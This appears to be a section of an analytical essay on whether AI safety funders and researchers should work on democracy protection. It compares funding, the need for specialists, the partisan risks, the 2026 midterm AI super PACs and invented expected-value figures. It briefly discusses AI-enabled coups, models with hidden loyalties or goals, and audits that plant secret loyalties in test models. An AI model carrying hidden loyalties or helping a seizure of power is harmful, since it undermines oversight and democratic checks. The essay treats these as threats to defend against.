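This makes the dependence argument narrower than the version its supporters usually defend. Protecting reporters, whistleblowers, prosecutors and judges would help to manage frontier AI. Stopping deepfakes of candidates would help much less, unless the fakes put someone in office who then targeted those people. Democracies' advantage also depends on information that a government can hide. If the United States moved frontier AI into a classified national project, it would still hold elections, but its citizens might learn of a near-disaster as late as they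 learned about the bombs in North Carolina.

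## Whether safety researchers and funders should work on it

Someone who accepts that AI threatens democracy, and that preventing this is part of AI safety, can still think the field should leave most of the work to others. A safety researcher who spends a year on elections has one less year for finding hidden goals in models, and election lawyers may do the election work better.

### How much money and how many people

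Protecting American democracy is already a large philanthropic field. *Field in Focus* (Griffin, Lobeck and colleagues, 2024) estimated that foundations gave between $2.7 billion and $3.4 billion a year to it in 2021 and 2022. The report comes from Democracy Fund, which makes such grants and wants others to make more, so it stresses that this is at most 0.7% of American giving. The definition of the field is also broad, with 70% of the funders surveyed including work on social and racial justice.

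*‘We will not be intimidated into silence’* (Beaty, 2026) reports that George Soros's Open Society Foundations have since pledged $300 million over five years and the MacArthur Foundation $100 million over two. The Ford Foundation has given more than $1 billion through one programme over ten years.

AI safety was much smaller until recently. Its best-known funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The funder's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical safety, security and training new people at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and probably over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed as much as in all of 2025. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control.

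Far fewer people work on AI-enabled power concentration. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million, though it said more money was available privately. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* opened a second public round in 2026, with typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year.

| How one defines the problem | Known funding | People | What an extra $1 million adds |
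|---|---|---|---|
| American democracy in general | About $3 billion a year | No good count | 0.03% |
| AI safety | Over $1 billion from one funder in 2026 | About 1,000 on alignment and control | At most 0.1% |
| AI-enabled power concentration | $4 million in public grants by September 2025 | A few dozen | At most 25% |

AI-enabled power concentration is about 750 times as neglected as democracy in general, according to the last column. That figure exaggerates the difference, partly because it omits private money and the Longview grants. Judges, legislators and reporters would also help to stop an AI-enabled coup, but their salaries aren't counted as spending on the problem. Longview accepts proposals for such general defences because many checks and balances work against any seizure of power.

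People can also make almost any problem look neglected by defining it narrowly. For example, hardly anyone works on fake recordings of candidates for county sheriff. In the formula for the good done by an extra dollar, a narrower problem scores higher on neglectedness but lower on scale, because solving 1% of a small problem does less good. Narrowing the problem therefore changes the result only if most of the harm is in the part that remains. That is plausible for AI-enabled coups if one most fears a permanent dictatorship, but not for fake recordings of sheriff candidates.

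### Work that needs AI specialists and work that doesn't

The MacArthur Foundation's *Committing $100 Million to Protect Democracy* includes a $10 million grant to the Campaign Legal Center, partly to protect voters through lawsuits. The center's lawyers don't need to know how a language model works, and neither do people who register voters or campaign to change how a country appoints its judges.

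Most of the twelve areas on Longview's list do need such knowledge. To guard against hidden loyalties, for example, a developer could give an independent registry a digital fingerprint of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inspectors could then check that an army is running the same model that passed the audit. Longview warns that a government could misuse these mechanisms to control how companies train their models, so their design matters too.

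Training AI to obey the law takes both legal and technical expertise. Suppose an official gives an AI system an order that looks lawful, but the system predicts that a court would strike it down. The system may help with a crime if it obeys, but refusing means acting on its own forecast of what judges will decide. A constitutional lawyer can say when human officials should refuse an order, but only an engineer can find out whether a model applies that rule reliably.

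| Work | What AI specialists contribute |
|---|---|
| Auditing models for hidden loyalties | Nearly everything |
| Training AI to obey the law | The training and testing, while lawyers work out the rules |
| Rules for government use of AI | Knowledge of what records a system can keep and whether they can be trusted |
| Measuring AI persuasion | The models, while political scientists design the experiments |
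| Protecting whistleblowers at AI companies | Judging how serious a disclosure is |
| Voter registration and court reform | Almost nothing |

People seem to be the scarcest resource in AI safety at the moment. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. If an expert on auditing models spends a year registering voters, which a volunteer could do, an audit may not happen as a result.

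Money is easier to share, because a safety funder could give $5 million to election lawyers without taking a researcher off a project. Somebody would still have to choose the lawyers, and Coefficient Giving is short of grantmakers' time, but a funder can give through an organisation that specialises in choosing such grants. Griffin and colleagues found that these intermediaries were becoming more common.

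Funders would find it hard to tell whether their money helped. Kristin Goss, who studies philanthropy at Duke University, told Beaty that foundations struggle to measure the impact of democracy work because they are trying to change deep and long-standing things. Much of AI safety has the same problem, since nobody can count prevented catastrophes. But auditors can at least test their methods by planting a secret loyalty in a test model and seeing whether colleagues find it.

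### What the main organisations recommend and fund

80,000 Hours mostly recommends the specialised work: training AI to follow the law, auditing models, building tools that help people reason and coordinate, and developing policies that spread access to advanced AI. It worries that even this work could backfire. Publicity about coups might inspire ambitious people to attempt one. Stronger government oversight of AI companies might stop an executive from seizing power but make it easier for an official to do so. It therefore prefers work that would be of little use to someone planning a coup, such as audits, over detailed accounts of how a takeover might happen.

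By that standard, Forethought's report on coups was one of the riskier projects, though people designing safeguards need to know what they are guarding against. Forethought now also helps recruit people to work on power concentration. It runs the form where 80,000 Hours readers can express interest, passes their details to other researchers, and can sometimes help with funding or mentorship.

Longview, one of the few public funders of this sort of work, treats it as a priority but not as part of AI safety. It asks applicants to concentrate on extreme power concentration "rather than adjacent issues like AI safety", and it rejects proposals that are partisan or meant to influence elections.

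Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. The funder also describes grants of more than $70 million to Redwood Research and $68 million to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. None of the grants it singles out is for protecting democracy, but they may still help. 80,000 Hours lists Redwood among the organisations that have studied power concentration or taken an interest in it, and looking for hidden goals in AI systems overlaps with looking for hidden loyalties. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed in January 2026. The funder expected its giving in that area to keep growing, but planned for its staff to spend more time looking for gaps themselves.

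None of these organisations recommends that safety researchers move into ordinary election work.

### The cost of appearing partisan

Much of the money and many of the people in AI safety have come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its members have argued for years about whether to defend American democracy.

*Destabilization of the United States* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safety researchers and funders should work on protecting democracy. Its author wrote it in 2022 and published it a day after somebody tried to assassinate Donald Trump. It argues that political breakdown in the United States would set back work on AI, pandemics and climate change, and might also wipe out the American fortunes that pay for much of that work. The post cites a model in which countries that are only partly democratic, and whose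 politics divide along ethnic lines, have a 4% chance each year of falling into civil conflict, or about 22% over six years. But the author doubts that the model fits the United States, because being partly democratic may matter only as a sign of a weak government. The author is very confident that the problem is hard to solve, and has very low confidence in most of the proposed solutions.

Critics on the forum have raised two main objections. One is that the movement can't work on this without upsetting tens of millions of voters, many of whom think the real threat to democracy comes from universities, the media and large technology companies. The other is that rich and experienced groups already compete to shape American politics, so a small movement is unlikely to change the result. Some add that the movement's members tend to have technical backgrounds, whereas success in politics depends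 on charm and an understanding of people.

Supporters reply that a serious enough threat would justify some damage to the movement's reputation. They also point out that effective altruists improved global health charity by comparing what different programmes achieve, and could do the same for democracy charities. The second reply is more promising, because it relies on a skill the movement already has and doesn't require winning over voters. But it requires comparable results, which Goss says are hard to get.

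This stems from a disagreement about how likely the danger is. After the 2024 election, one sceptic offered to bet at nine to one that the next presidential election would be about as free and fair as the last three. Another participant answered that even a 1% to 5% chance of a rigged election would be alarming. The sceptic could also win the bet and still be wrong about the danger, because the next election might be fair while the government weakens the checks that later elections depend on.

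Appearing partisan would harm AI safety work, because safety laws need support from both parties and researchers need to be able to work with whoever is in office. Beaty reports that the Trump administration has singled out the Soros family for attack, and that Trump's allies in Congress have asked the tax authorities and the Justice Department to investigate nonprofits. If a foundation that pays for a large share of alignment research also paid for lawsuits against a president, a political attack on the lawsuits could interrupt the research.

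A project can be legal for an American charitable foundation to fund and still look partisan to one party's supporters. Foundations may not support candidates or parties, but they may fund voter registration, journalism and work on holding governments to account. Audits that check whether military AI is loyal to a president look less partisan, because each party expects the other to hold the presidency sooner or later. They might look more partisan if the first audit to find a problem embarrassed a sitting president.

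A broader movement would also bring allies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who says that Congress will act on AI one way or another and that organised groups of voters will shape the law. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that AI safety would become an "omnicause" and that the resulting laws would leave out extinction risk. In a poll cited in the article, people ranked existential risk last among their worries about AI. This gives both views some support, because a campaign only about existential risk would struggle to attract voters, and a broader campaign might bargain that issue away.

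### What the 2026 midterms showed

In 2026 people concerned about AI safety entered electoral politics through super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, the main industry group, started with more than $100 million from investors and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action, on the pro-safety side, received $20 million from Anthropic. *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026) describes the group as bipartisan, with one PAC for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both.

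The industry's groups did poorly. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts groups funded by the AI and cryptocurrency industries together. It reports that they had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, and had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that two populist groups that oppose the industry campaigned against 11 candidates, all of whom lost.

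The industry's opponents deserve little credit for this, because Democrats won almost everywhere. If Republicans were going to lose three-quarters of the competitive races whatever anyone spent, a group that backed the Republican in twelve of them would expect to lose nine, even if its opponents hadn't changed a single vote. The opponents also outspent their direct rivals. Gage counts $44.4 million from safety groups and their populist allies, and $27.9 million from AI-focused groups on the industry's side. In June, Fortune (2026) looked at 35 elections and concluded that AI companies on both sides were getting very little for their money.

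Poll results on how much voters cared about AI depended on the question. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI mattered to their vote, but fewer than 0.5% of people in a poll for the New York Times mentioned AI or data centres when naming their most important issue in their own words. After the election, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concluded that AI didn't seem to have decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. The clearest results were in those local votes, where voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 data-centre measures by Gage's count. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also reports that anger about data centres helped Democrats.

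The midterms weaken the claim that people who worry about AI only harm their cause by entering politics. Their position was popular, since most Americans already thought AI was developing too fast, and they could offer it to both parties. Defending democracy is different because the two parties disagree about who is attacking it. The election also provides almost no evidence about whether nonpartisan projects succeed, such as protecting whistleblowers or auditing the software that manages voter rolls. The super PACs did neither and instead asked voters to choose particular candidates, which charitable foundations may not do.

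People who fear concentrated power may also dislike political spending by AI companies. Anthropic spent $20 million in support of stricter rules for its own industry, but it was still an AI company using its money to influence who would write those rules.

### A worked comparison

All the numbers in this example are invented. A $30 million programme of general democracy work lowers the chance that American institutions break down by half a percentage point. If they do break down, the chance of losing control of AI is five points higher. The programme therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe by:

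*0.5% × 5 points = 0.025 points*

That is one chance in 4,000. Reducing the risk of a catastrophe that could kill everyone by that much might be well worth $30 million. But if spending the money on alignment research instead would reduce the risk by 0.06 percentage points, somebody who accepts only the dependence argument should choose the research.

The direct-harm argument adds a second benefit, which is a lower risk of lasting dictatorship. If broken institutions also make such a dictatorship ten percentage points more likely, the programme reduces that risk by 0.5% × 10, or 0.05 percentage points. How much this adds to the total benefit depends on how bad a lasting dictatorship would be compared with losing control of AI.

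A third option is to spend the $30 million on audits for hidden loyalties. Say they remove 0.03 points of the risk of losing control, because they sometimes catch a model's own hidden goals, and 0.08 points of the risk of dictatorship. The table adds up the benefits, counting a point of dictatorship risk in full, by half or not at all:

| How bad a lasting dictatorship would be | Democracy programme | Alignment research | Audits |
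|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 0.025 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Half as bad as losing control of AI | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Just as bad | 0.075 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

In the bottom row the democracy programme overtakes alignment research, so the direct-harm argument can change what a funder should do. But the argument strengthens the case for audits even more, because they act directly on one way of seizing power. This result depends on the invented figures. If a funder thinks courts would stop more coups than audits would, they should prefer the democracy programme.

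Half a percentage point for $30 million is probably too high an estimate. American foundations already spend about $3 billion a year on democracy, a hundred times as much. If all of that money worked equally well, it would lower the chance of breakdown by 50 percentage points every year, which is hard to believe. The next $30 million should achieve less than the average, because funders tend to support the best projects first. An unusually good project could still beat the average, and new threats from AI may have created opportunities for such projects that existing funders haven't noticed. If the true effect were a twentieth of a percentage point, every figure in the democracy column would be ten times smaller, and the programme would come last in every row.

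The estimate should also include the harm from appearing partisan. Suppose the programme associates AI safety with one party and makes a safety law one percentage point less likely to pass, and that the law would have cut the risk of losing control by three points. The expected risk then rises by 0.03 points, slightly more than the 0.025-point reduction from the dependence argument. A foundation with no connection to AI safety could run the same programme without this effect.
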